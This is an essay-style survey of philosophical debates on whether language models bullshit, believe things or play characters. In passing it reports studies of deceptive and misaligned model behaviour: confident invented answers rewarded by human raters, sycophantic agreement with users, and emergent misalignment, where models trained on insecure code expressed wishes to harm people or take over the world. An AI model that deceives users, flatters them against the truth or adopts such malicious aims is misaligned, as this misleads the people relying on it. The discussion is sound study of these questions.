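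Judging only the output also has problems. The honest technician's report, with its wrong figures, may not further anyone's inquiry, but it would be odd to call it bullshit. And one of ChatGPT's invented references would stop being bullshit if it happened to match a real article. Hicks and his co-authors can reply that we already have words for bad output, such as "false" and "fabricated", and that we need another for a fault in the source. They can add that the philosopher didn't have to trust Claude's report. He could compare each criticism with his own draft, which makes this one of the easily checked tasks that AI Snake Oil approved of.

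These replies save the definition, but the word "bullshit" is still too broad to help anyone choose between models, because it applies equally to one that is wrong once in a thousand answers and one that is wrong half the time. Andrew Routledge makes a similar complaint about the word's use in universities. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), he asks for memorable concepts that pick out particular kinds of bad output or use. In a longer article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), he argues that talk of bullshit undermines efforts to reduce the harm these tools do in education. But he also thinks that Gunkel and Coghlan don't fully answer the original argument on its own terms. That seems fair, since the argument is about how models produce text, and Gunkel and Coghlan respond by proposing to judge the text itself.

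### Can something be indifferent if it could never have cared?

Other critics think it makes no sense to say that a model writes without regard for truth. The orator could have cared whether God guided the Founding Fathers, and we criticise him because he didn't. The blog post *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that a model has no beliefs or desires, so calling it indifferent to truth is like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output.

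Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that distinguishing soft from hard bullshit doesn't avoid this problem, though it was meant to. Even the definition of soft bullshit refers to the speaker's agenda, and in their view ChatGPT has none. They think the argument for hard bullshit changes the subject twice, first from the intentions a chatbot has to the intentions people can ascribe to it, and then from the chatbot to its developers.

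Hicks and his co-authors reject the word "hallucination" partly because it makes a program sound like a person, but their own term, "bullshitter", does the same. Pantsar and Fabry would prefer to drop such metaphors and call a wrong answer "inaccurate" or "wrong".

Hicks and his co-authors can reply that by indifference they mean only the absence of concern. Frankfurt often describes it this way, for instance when he writes that the bullshitter pays no attention to the truth. With their answer about the rock added, the charge is that a model produces sentences that look like claims about the world, by a process in which the truth of those sentences plays no part. This is probably the best version of the argument, because it doesn't depend on any view about minds. But it gives up the moral criticism that made "bullshit" such a forceful word, and it turns the charge into a factual claim, which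 might be false.

### Models trained to give correct answers

Gunkel and Coghlan think this view is already false of some models. They argue that a model trained further to give correct answers appears to track the truth, so calling it wholly indifferent to truth is misleading. The 2024 article is mainly about a program that predicts text. Its evidence that tools don't help much comes from 2023, when ChatGPT often failed to write problems in a form that the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha could use. Current models use such tools far better. When post-training uses answers that a computer can check, correctness directly affects which outputs become more likely.

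Frankfurt's essay suggests a reply. His bullshitter does look at the facts when they affect whether he will get away with what he says. A model trained against a checker could resemble a student who learns the dates of battles only because the examiner knows them. This student gives the same answers as one who cares about history, except on questions that the examiner can't mark.

So training on checked answers limits where the charge could make a practical difference, but doesn't refute it. To find such a difference, we would have to look at questions where nobody could check the model's answers during training, or where people rewarded something other than accuracy. Researchers have started to measure this, for example with the "Bullshit Index" in *Machine Bullshit*.

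### Whose indifference?

Part of the disagreement arises because different critics may be accusing the model, its designers, or its training process of indifference to truth.

If the charge of indifference to truth is against the model, and indifference is an attitude, then the charge depends on whether a model has beliefs that it could disregard. If indifference only means that truth played no part in producing the text, the charge is too strong even for a model that has only been pretrained. Most people who wrote that Canberra is the capital of Australia did so because it is, so the truth influenced the model through their writing. Hicks and his co-authors allow for this when they describe ChatGPT as tracking truth only indirectly and incidentally. The narrower claim that nothing checked a particular sentence before the user saw it is true of many answers that a model writes straight off,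 but not when an assistant first looks up the relevant page or runs the code and corrects it.

Designers can care about truth, so they can be accused of disregarding it. In *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?*, Gorrieri (2024) proposes three conditions for bullshit: the speaker disregards truth, doesn't say so, and has an ulterior motive. A politician trying to win votes by praising the nation's sense of duty would meet all three. Gorrieri argues that ChatGPT does too, because OpenAI built it to sound plausible, it answers confidently without mentioning that its answers rest on probabilities, and OpenAI wants to keep users in the chat.

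The last two conditions are open to question. A company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to give them correct answers, at least where they would notice a mistake. A clear warning that the assistant makes things up would count against concealment. Frankfurt excludes "bull sessions", in which friends try out opinions they may not hold, because everyone present knows they are doing this. Pantsar and Fabry found no evidence that OpenAI's developers set out to deceive users about what the chatbot is for.

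Designers' original aim may not determine what a product is for. Routledge draws on several philosophical accounts of function, including one that Larry Wright published in 1973. Roughly, Wright held that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. On this account, if companies keep an assistant running because its code works and its answers are correct, then giving correct answers is part of its function, even if its developers only wanted it to sound human. The remaining charge against designers is carelessness. A company may have released a product that it knew would invent references and let it present them confidently, but that has to be judged separately for each company and product.

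DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that training makes models indifferent to truth. On this account, human raters prefer confident, complete and courteous answers and mark down those that admit ignorance, so reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches the model to sound as if it knows. In one example, from October 2024, a user asks a model for the time in Tokyo. The model gives it to the minute, and when the user points out that it has no clock, it apologises and admits that it couldn't have known. DeVilling calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". Despite the paper's title, this isn't lying, since it doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive.

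The argument also applies to well-calibrated models, meaning those that are right about 70% of the time when they are 70% confident, and likewise at other levels. DeVilling imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. The model is well calibrated, but if it phrases every answer as a flat statement, a reader who believes them all will accept 15 wrong answers without warning.

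This version avoids the objection about minds because it is about what people reward. But DeVilling overstates it by holding that the rewards contain no incentive to be truthful. Raters often recognise a wrong answer and mark it down, so there is an incentive, though it is weak and varies with the question and the rater. The examples also don't show that human ratings are to blame. A model that has only been pretrained could give a time for Tokyo too, because a time usually follows such a question.

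DeVilling's diagnosis suggests a remedy: reward models for citing sources, declining to answer when they lack evidence, and expressing as much confidence as the evidence supports. If that worked, the models would no longer be indifferent to truth. But on Hicks and his co-authors' account, even a model that had learned to admit ignorance whenever it should would still be bullshitting, because it would still be predicting the next token.

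## The view that models believe and understand some things

If a model admits ignorance whenever it should, inflationists describe it more simply, as knowing some things and being able to tell what it doesn't know. Few of them think models have minds just like ours. But if models have even some beliefs, they can be honest or dishonest.

### The pen pal

In 1992 Harnad, who posed the symbol-grounding problem, used the example of a pen pal to explain Alan Turing's test for machine thought. Suppose you exchange letters for years with someone you never meet, and their letters are coherent, well informed and responsive to yours. You would conclude that your pen pal has a mind. If a machine could write the same letters, Harnad argued, it would be arbitrary to deny that it had a mind just because it was a machine.

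Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that behaviour that would support ascribing beliefs to a hidden human correspondent also supports ascribing them to a language model, unless something defeats the inference. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, shows how the inference can be defeated. It followed simple rules, such as turning a user's statement into a question. Some people briefly thought it had a mind, but a longer exchange or a look at the rules was enough to correct them.

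The rule puts the burden of proof on the deflationist, who can reply that the model learned to write by predicting text that people had written, whereas the human pen pal learned by living among people. We might therefore expect the model to sound like someone with beliefs whether or not it has any. How much this reply weakens the case that models have beliefs depends partly on what a belief is.

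### Beliefs as explanations of behaviour

According to a standard version of interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has such states explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use this version in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* The best-known defenders of interpretationism are Dennett and Donald Davidson.

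Someone playing against a chess program will predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen than by trying to follow its code. For Dennett, this predictive success justifies talking about what the program wants. Davidson and David Lewis put more weight on the overall pattern, requiring that an interpreter be able to make sense of a creature as largely rational and largely right about the world.

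On this view, we attribute beliefs and desires together. We can't predict what a model will do just from its belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but if it also wants to help the user, we can predict that it will answer "Canberra" in a quiz, address a letter to the Australian parliament there, and correct a travel plan that puts the parliament in Sydney. If the model does all this and much more of the same kind, an interpretationist will say that it believes Canberra is the capital.

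Lederman and Mahowald stress that, under interpretationism, a believer doesn't need particular inner states, great intelligence or consciousness. They also point out that a model can coin a name for a thing that nobody has named before, which is hard to explain if models are like photocopiers. No human author used the name for that thing, so the model can't have inherited the reference from its training text. They argue that, for anyone with some confidence in interpretationism, such cases are evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

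Critics object that a theory with such low standards would attribute beliefs to too many things. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* makes this objection about AI systems in particular, and Grzankowski and colleagues note that a permissive version would count simple chatbots and chess computers as believers. Block's imaginary machine is an even harder case because it only looks up stored replies, yet its conversation would be as easy to interpret as a person's.

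Interpretationists also have to deal with behaviour that fits more than one set of beliefs and desires. Suppose a user insists that Australia's capital is Sydney, and the model agrees. It may have changed its mind, in which case it is honest but wrong, or it may still believe that the capital is Canberra and be dishonest in order to please the user. Asking again in neutral terms, as Ren and colleagues did, can help to separate the two, but there may be cases that no amount of further behaviour would settle.

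In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system has quasi-beliefs if it behaves as interpretationists require of a believer, and this leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. A deflationist can accept that models have quasi-beliefs, so the remaining disagreement is about what, if anything, quasi-beliefs lack that real beliefs have.

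### Beliefs as inner states

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a system believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia only if something inside it represents Canberra as the capital and plays the right part in causing what the system does. Good behaviour is evidence of such an inner state, but a model could behave well without having one.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that models represent the world. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from rival theories and try to show that models meet them all. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

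One condition is that the inner state carries information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to use Othello-GPT's internal activity to classify each of the board's 64 squares as black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7% of the time. But a probe might find information that the model never uses, so another condition is that the state affects what the system does. When the researchers edited the internal activity to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

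Other theories require inner states to combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, and the relations between them to mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. GPT-3 did well on a test of the second requirement, though it had never processed an image. After seeing examples that matched words for reds with numerical colour codes, it could match words for blues with their codes.

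The remaining condition, which some philosophers accept, is that a state represents something only if a selection process favoured it for keeping track of that thing. For instance, natural selection favoured toads that respond to small, dark, moving objects because those toads caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training plays the same role, because it keeps parameters that reduce prediction errors. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that training selects only for tracking tokens. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that keeping track of the world can help a model predict tokens, since some grasp of physics makes it easier to predict the next word of a physics textbook.

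Supporters of this view admit that the evidence is mixed. The rules of Othello are like a grammar, in that they permit some moves and forbid others, so a model of the board is quite different from a model of physical objects. Other researchers have suggested that Othello-GPT chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles.

Goldstein and Levinstein point to a framework by Beckmann and Queloz that distinguishes three levels of understanding in models. At the first level, a model has a concept, such as "capital city". At the second, it also keeps track of facts that connect concepts, such as which city is the capital of which country. At the third, it has found a compact principle that links many facts, so it doesn't have to memorise each one. A model could reach the third level in arithmetic and still rely on memorised facts in history.

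Grace Helton argues that people believe something only if they can give it up when they meet strong evidence against it. Since a model's parameters don't change after training, this seems to rule out beliefs in models. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn within a conversation. If a user pastes in a report that the Australian government has moved to Perth, the model can name Perth as the capital for the rest of that conversation, although it will go back to Canberra in the next one. They see this as a kind of forgetting, which people do too. A person who forgot every correction overnight would be a poor source, but she would still have beliefs during the day.

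### What models want and do

Having beliefs about the world takes more than representing it. Interpretationists, and representationalists such as Fodor, hold that beliefs must work together with desires to guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein find the case that models represent the world strong, but they leave open whether models have desires and act on them.

Writing text can be a way of acting. We would readily ascribe beliefs and desires to a person whose whole life took place in writing, and some models now control robots too. Agents that write software are an even better example, because they break a goal into steps and change their plans when a test fails. We can often predict what such an agent will do next by asking what it is trying to achieve and what state it thinks the program is in.

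Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications in ascribing desires to an agent. The user chooses the agent's goal, and the agent typically starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Neither seems decisive, because an employee can want to finish a job that her boss chose, and a man with severe amnesia can want lunch. A more worrying complication is that many sources shape an agent's behaviour, including pretraining, post-training, the developer's instructions and the user's request. If these conflict and nothing determines which takes priority, the agent may have no coherent set of desires.

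They think instability may be the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer, which is hard to reconcile with a settled view of the world. One response is to treat each conversation as a separate agent. In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein says he and Lederman defend this view. He thinks it is misguided to look for a single set of beliefs and desires for the whole model.

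A drawback of this response is that two conversations that differ only in the wording of a question might contain agents that disagree about a fact, although neither had any evidence that the other lacked. We do not usually think beliefs are so easy to acquire.

Another response is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and lies when lying helps it do so. This claim can be tested, which keeps inflationists from using it to explain away any inconsistency. If the model is trying to please, its answers should vary with what users want to hear and stay the same when only the punctuation changes.

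### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*. They argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, "on par with humans", that makes assertions, knows and wants things, and makes plans and acts on them. They don't claim that its mind is exactly like ours, and they deliberately say nothing about whether it is conscious.

Cappelen and Dever start from everyday observations. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. They argue that anything that reliably answers varied questions on a topic knows something about it, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. Someone who grants that ChatGPT answers questions will therefore find it hard to deny that it has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and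 goals. We give students tests because correct answers are a sign of knowledge, and Cappelen and Dever ask why we should treat ChatGPT's answers differently.

They treat the model's behaviour as evidence of a mind, whereas Goldstein and Levinstein rely on a theory of belief and on research into the model's inner workings. They don't claim that having a mind is the same thing as behaving this way. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. In their view, the Chinese Room and the octopus likewise show only that the evidence could mislead us, which isn't enough to change their conclusion.

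They also claim that people can tell things with minds from things without them, and they would put our success rate well above 99%. But we built up that record by judging people, animals and objects such as refrigerators, none of which was trained to imitate human writing. In the murder example, the knife and the body are no longer good evidence against Jones if we discover that he is an actor on a film set. A sceptic can say that learning how developers train language models weakens the evidence that the models have minds in a similar way.

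Cappelen and Dever would ask the sceptic to name a feature that minds need and models lack. This is a fair demand, but meeting it, or showing that nobody can, may require looking at how models work, which Cappelen and Dever hope to avoid.

### "It only predicts the next word"

The most common objection to inflationism is that a model only predicts the next word. Cappelen and Dever call the crudest form of this objection the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. Similarly, a model might both predict the next word and understand what it writes.

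Grzankowski and colleagues sort the better versions of the objection into four kinds. Each version appeals either to how developers trained the model or to how it works. Each is also meant to show either that we can explain the model's behaviour without mental descriptions, or that those descriptions can't apply because the model lacks something that a mind requires.

| | Mental descriptions are superfluous | Mental descriptions are excluded |
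|---|---|---|
| Appeal to training | A model reports feelings because its training text was full of people reporting theirs. | A model can't understand language because it never learned to work out what other speakers meant. |
| Appeal to mechanism | Apparent assertions are just successful predictions of tokens, so we don't need beliefs to explain them. | Multiplying matrices is a disembodied process, and only something with a body can feel pain. |

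To show that mental descriptions are superfluous, a sceptic has to establish both that the mental and non-mental explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and that the non-mental explanation is better.

Explanations at different levels often don't compete. A woman reaches for a glass because she wants a drink, and also because certain neurons fired. Some philosophers think the neurons leave her desire with nothing to explain, but their argument applies to people as much as to models. A sceptic who accepts both explanations of the woman's behaviour needs to say why token prediction and belief can't both explain a model's behaviour.

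Explaining a model's output by its training may not rule out a mental explanation either. Next-token prediction covers a huge range of tasks because the training text contains so many kinds of writing. After "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", the next word is "mortal", which completes the argument. Predicting that word is completing a piece of reasoning, just as predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is doing a sum. So a model trained to predict text might have learned to reason in order to do it.

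Keller and Eisenmann similarly use evolution to argue that a simple objective can lead to complicated ways of meeting it. Evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, but it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

A sceptic can reply that describing the task as reasoning doesn't show that a model solves it by reasoning. The argument about Socrates is famous enough for a model to complete from memory. If we change the words to "All glorps are purple, Tib is a glorp, therefore Tib is", a model could still get "purple" by copying the word after "are". This trick fails if Tib is not a glorp, since nothing then follows about its colour, but another trick could handle the word "not". A system that handled every variation would need either an enormous stock of tricks or a process that functions as logical inference.

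The sceptic is right that a model may fail to learn logic from its examples. Grzankowski and his co-authors accept this, and claim only that nothing about the training objective prevents a model from learning it. The same objective can produce both memorisation and a general method. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that researchers trained to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network memorised the training examples, getting all of them right but doing poorly on new sums. After 10,000 passes through the examples, it had learned a general method that amounts to placing the numbers around a circle and adding by moving along it. It then discarded the memorised answers.

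The researchers identified the network's method by testing it on new sums and examining its internal activity. Researchers can do similar work on commercial assistants, but it succeeds only for some prompts. Keller and Eisenmann report that researchers who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas could trace two steps inside the model, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. This looks much more like drawing a conclusion than recalling a phrase.

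Suppose the two explanations do compete. The non-mental one, that the model predicts tokens, is simpler because it doesn't assume the model has beliefs. But it is less informative, because it fits whatever a model writes. In a classic psychological test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the ball, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. If a model passes because it can keep track of what people believe, we should expect it to pass other tests of that ability. Knowing only that it predicts tokens gives us no particular reason to expect this.

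The sceptic may say that a model that matches superficial patterns will go wrong when the story changes slightly. Grzankowski and his co-authors answer that this prediction follows from the hypothesis of superficial matching, not from the fact that models predict tokens. They seem right, though they go too far in suggesting that we can predict nothing from the training objective. It gives us some reason to expect, for example, that a model will do better when the correct answer is a common phrase than when it is a strange one. But a sceptic who relies on superficial matching needs evidence about how models perform, and the claim that they only predict the next word doesn't provide it.

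To rule out all mental descriptions, the sceptic has to show that a model lacks some feature and that the mental state in question requires it. Bender and her co-authors argued in 2021 that a language model's text isn't based on any representation of the reader's state of mind, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and his co-authors doubt this. They find it plausible that models learn to represent what people think and want, especially when developers train them on human ratings. They suggest this more than demonstrate it, but their suggestion is enough to show that models don't obviously lack such representations. The sceptic also has to show that the mental state requires the missing feature, and cognitive scientists still disagree about whether pain or consciousness requires a body.

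### Why beliefs are easier to accept than feelings

The objection is much stronger when it concerns a model's reports of its feelings. If a model writes "I feel lonely", the many similar sentences in its training text plausibly explain why. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that this explanation competes with the hypothesis that the model is lonely.

It is much harder to predict the conclusions of unfamiliar arguments without some way of working them out than to predict what lonely people write without being lonely. A cheerful novelist can write a convincing lonely character, and a model can likewise describe feelings it doesn't have. Its reports of feelings are therefore poor evidence that it has them, though this doesn't prove that it has none. By the same reasoning, the sentence "I believe that Canberra is the capital" is weak evidence of belief. The model's actions are better evidence,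 such as whether it sends a letter meant for Australia's capital to Canberra.

Grzankowski and his co-authors call their position modest inflationism. They are more willing to say that models have knowledge, beliefs and desires than that models are conscious, because on some plausible accounts the first three require relatively little. On Fodor's account, a belief is an internal state that has a content, can be true or false, and has the right causes and effects. Many theorists think that consciousness requires a high degree of integration, emotional sensitivity and self-awareness, which are hard to establish even in animals.

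Someone could object that Fodor's account leaves out the discomfort people often feel when they meet evidence against their beliefs, which some theories treat as part of the nature of belief. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that even if the account doesn't capture everything about human belief, it may still describe a real and simpler kind of mental state that models could have. Schwitzgebel suggests a similar compromise, using "belief*" to mean belief without any commitment to consciousness.

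A deflationist who thinks that genuine belief requires consciousness will deny that these simpler states are mental. That dispute may have no quick solution, but we can ask about honesty without settling it. Suppose a state inside a model represents Canberra as Australia's capital and guides the rest of the model's work, but the model tells a user "Sydney" because the user would like to hear it. The model's statement conflicts with the information it acts on, and the user has good reason to want to know that, whatever we call the state.

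## The view that the speaker is a character, or a store of other people's writing

Suppose a user asks a model to answer as Aristotle, and it writes that the Sun goes round the Earth. Later, the same model helps someone else work out when the Earth will be closest to the Sun. Its statement as Aristotle conflicts with information it relies on elsewhere, but calling the statement dishonest would be as odd as accusing an actor playing Hamlet of lying when he says he is the Prince of Denmark.

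Some people think that everything a model writes, even as a helpful assistant, is the words of a character. Others think that the words belong to the people who wrote the training text, and that a model gives us access to their writing much as a library does. Both groups accept that the output contains real information, but they deny that the model itself is telling anyone anything.

### Playing a part

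Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues that a bare model, meaning the trained network without the software around it, has no beliefs. If we give it the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. If we give it a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, it will add "the Shire" in the same way. Shanahan thinks the difference between an answer about the world and an answer about a novel exists only for the people who read them.

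Inflationists would object that a network may need to track the difference between fact and fiction to predict text well, since people write about astronauts and hobbits differently. But Shanahan has another reason to deny that a bare model has beliefs. He thinks a believer must be able to check its beliefs against the world and revise them, and a bare model has nothing to check them against.

Whether "belief" is the right word therefore depends partly on what the network is connected to. Shanahan finds the word "a little less misleading" for a system that consults outside sources and revises its answers to match. A camera strengthens the case less than one might expect, because a model may write "This is a picture of a dog" when it has only detected a kennel. A robot that acts among people comes closer to having beliefs, but Shanahan remains cautious because its language model learned from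 text and not by living among speakers. He was describing systems from 2023 and earlier. Current assistants routinely search, run code and correct their answers, so by his standard the word fits them better.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) recommends thinking of simpler chatbots as actors playing characters. We can then keep using words like "knows" and "thinks" without ascribing to the model human qualities it lacks. This fits how early chatbots worked. The software added hidden text before the user's question to introduce a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI, and the model wrote the AI's next line. If the hidden text had introduced a compulsive liar, the model would have tried to write a liar's lines.

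### The assistant as a character

Developers now rely on post-training as well as hidden text to produce an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, argues that the assistant is still a character. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate all sorts of people, because that helps it predict what they will write or do. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to take into account what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know. Post-training then picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Marks and colleagues are wary of ascribing beliefs to the network, but they think we can sensibly ascribe them to the Assistant, as we can to David.

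Marks and colleagues' most striking evidence is that training on one task affects behaviour on others. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, the models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. Although the code has nothing to do with world domination, someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. The effect went away when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, since a well-meaning programmer would also do as the user asked. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

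These results suggest that training shifts groups of human traits together. They don't show whether the network has aims apart from the Assistant's, and Marks and colleagues leave that open. At one extreme, the network could be an alien agent with its own aims that only plays the Assistant. At the other, it could run the character as an operating system runs a program, with no aims of its own.

The evidence on this is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it produced the closing lines of a computer file, as a model with only pretraining might. That doesn't look like the work of an agent with aims. But they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message about a coin toss, where heads meant Claude would solve a dice problem and tails meant it would help poison a city's water. It continued with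 "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words and not the Assistant's. The pretrained model it came from typically gave the two about equal chances in such tests.

If the speaker is a character, honesty is one of the character's traits, while accuracy also depends on the network that generates its words. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50 °C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. An assistant's mistakes can likewise come from the character or from the network. If developers train the Assistant to be scrupulously honest but the network has learned the wrong boiling point, the Assistant will be honest but mistaken.

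This view has practical consequences for training. An assistant could protect confidential instructions by claiming not to know them or by declining to reveal them. Marks and colleagues expect that rewarding the false claim would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

### Fifteen characters from the past

Playing a character might change only what a model writes, or also what it treats as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this on two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B. Their 15 characters were ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of some period.

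For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin's first set included the claim that an invisible "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Since both sets are false, a model that became more likely to accept one set but not the other would probably be responding to the character.

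They got the models into character in four ways. The lightest was a prompt describing the person. Another prompt contained up to 32 biographical questions and answers without naming anyone. They also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 300 answers in the character's voice. The most thorough method, Open Character Training, starts from a short written account of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit this account over its usual ones, then trains it on descriptions of itself written in character.

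The models took on their parts convincingly. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked Llama for its name, birthplace and so on, it answered in character every time after the descriptive prompt and 98% of the time after the light fine-tuning. To find out whether anything had changed underneath, they used three measures:

- They trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, and set its scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They then looked at how far the character's false beliefs moved up this scale.
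- They had the model assert one of these beliefs, asked whether it was sure given that many experts disagree, and counted how often it stood by the claim.
- They asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim, and checked whether the model reasoned from it.

For comparison, they ran similar tests on models with emergent misalignment, which can also result from other training data, such as bad medical advice. The results for Llama were as follows.

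| Training | Shift in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After light fine-tuning, the model asserted that the aether exists and then usually took it back, often while still speaking as Darwin. In 65% of cases, the same models stood by true statements that the character would have accepted, so a habit of giving in to users doesn't fully explain the retractions. Prompting alone changed the models' answers much more than it changed the probe scores.

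Character training had a deeper effect. Llama defended most of the character's false beliefs afterward, and it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The probe result is a little less clear than the table suggests, because Sturgeon and colleagues describe the +0.124 figure in one place as a rise in the score and in another as a gap between the two sets of false statements. It may therefore not be strictly comparable with +0.05. But at a later layer, they report a gap of +0.201 after character training and slightly below zero after light fine-tuning, which also suggests that character training had the deeper effect. The shift was weaker in the smaller model, at +0.089.

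The figures for emergent misalignment come from different statements. The +0.28 probe shift is for the statements that moved most, which denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible. Even so, bad medical advice moved the probe further than a method designed to instil a character. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that light fine-tuning points the model at a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's view of the world.

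The researchers use "belief" only as shorthand for the probe scores and the behaviour together, and they warn that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds. That worry applies here because the existence of the aether sounds more plausible than most falsehoods. However, the two behavioural tests don't depend on the probe, and they also distinguish light fine-tuning from character training. The measures are also somewhat correlated across individual statements. In the lightly fine-tuned models, statements with low probe scores survived the challenge about 7% of the time, and those with high scores about 27%.

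### When a part stops being a part

An actor stops playing a role when the play ends, but the model produces the Assistant's words whenever anyone uses the product. In a debate quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, Chalmers argues that Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than role-playing it. Lindsey asks how this applies to a transcript in which the same model writes John F. Kennedy's lines and gives his year of birth as 1917. It sounds odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy, and if it is only playing him, it may only be playing the Assistant too.

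*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* answers that the Assistant character fits the model's real situation much better than Kennedy does. A model that took itself for Kennedy could discover the mistake from its own output, because it understands almost every common human and programming language and Kennedy did not. A model that takes itself for an AI assistant will find that users, files and programs behave as if it were one. So what the Assistant writes about itself can be largely true. How well the character fits the model's situation seems a better test of this than how long the model plays the part, since an actor could play Kennedy for forty years without ever having been president.

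*Fictionalism about Personas* defends the opposite view, that the Assistant is a fictional character the model generates. It argues that realists can't explain how training would give a model the character's mental states. We could still learn from such a character. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe and connects how we learn from it to how we learn from scientific instruments.

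Dung and Thormann (2026) find the distinction between role play and genuine agency ambiguous, and ask what kind of evidence would bear on it. If a model is only playing a part, it should drop the part's claims under pressure and not rely on them in other reasoning. In the experiment with historical characters, roughly this happened after light fine-tuning. Developers train the Assistant far more heavily, so its opinions may be more deeply held than those of a model prompted to play Aristotle. For most facts this makes no difference, because developers want the Assistant to be right whenever the network can be. It would matter if they trained the Assistant to affirm something that the network represents as false.

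### What a user is talking to

People who agree that there is a real interlocutor still disagree about what it is. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) describes the candidates Chalmers considers. He rejects the trained parameters because they are only numbers, which compute nothing until a machine runs them. He also rejects any particular machine, because it handles many conversations at once and can pass any of them to another machine between messages. A service can also switch from one model to another partway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same interlocutor. Chalmers concludes that the interlocutor is a thread, a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the step before.

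The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks this continuity is an illusion. Ten replies in one conversation might come from ten data centres, connected only by the written record. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports a comparison from Chalmers that helps to answer this. An Amazon shopping cart also runs on many machines around the world, but it is a real virtual object, and the customer can rely on finding the same items in it later.

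The shopping cart comparison shows that a thing can persist while the hardware changes, but not that the thing has a mind. Keeling and Street (2026) try to fill this gap in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They imagine Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons & Dragons as the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict that the Queen will snap at the bard for speaking out of turn, so an interpretationist might say she has beliefs. But we can predict everything the Queen does from what Roberta believes and wants, as well as when Roberta will step out of character to discuss the rules. The two players' minds explain the game at least as well as four minds would, so the Queen doesn't have a mind of her own.

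Keeling and Street argue that a model's character is different because nobody is playing it. Several models may contribute to one conversation. Outside a chat, a model also produces text that is hard to explain by any beliefs or desires, such as the computer file about cats.

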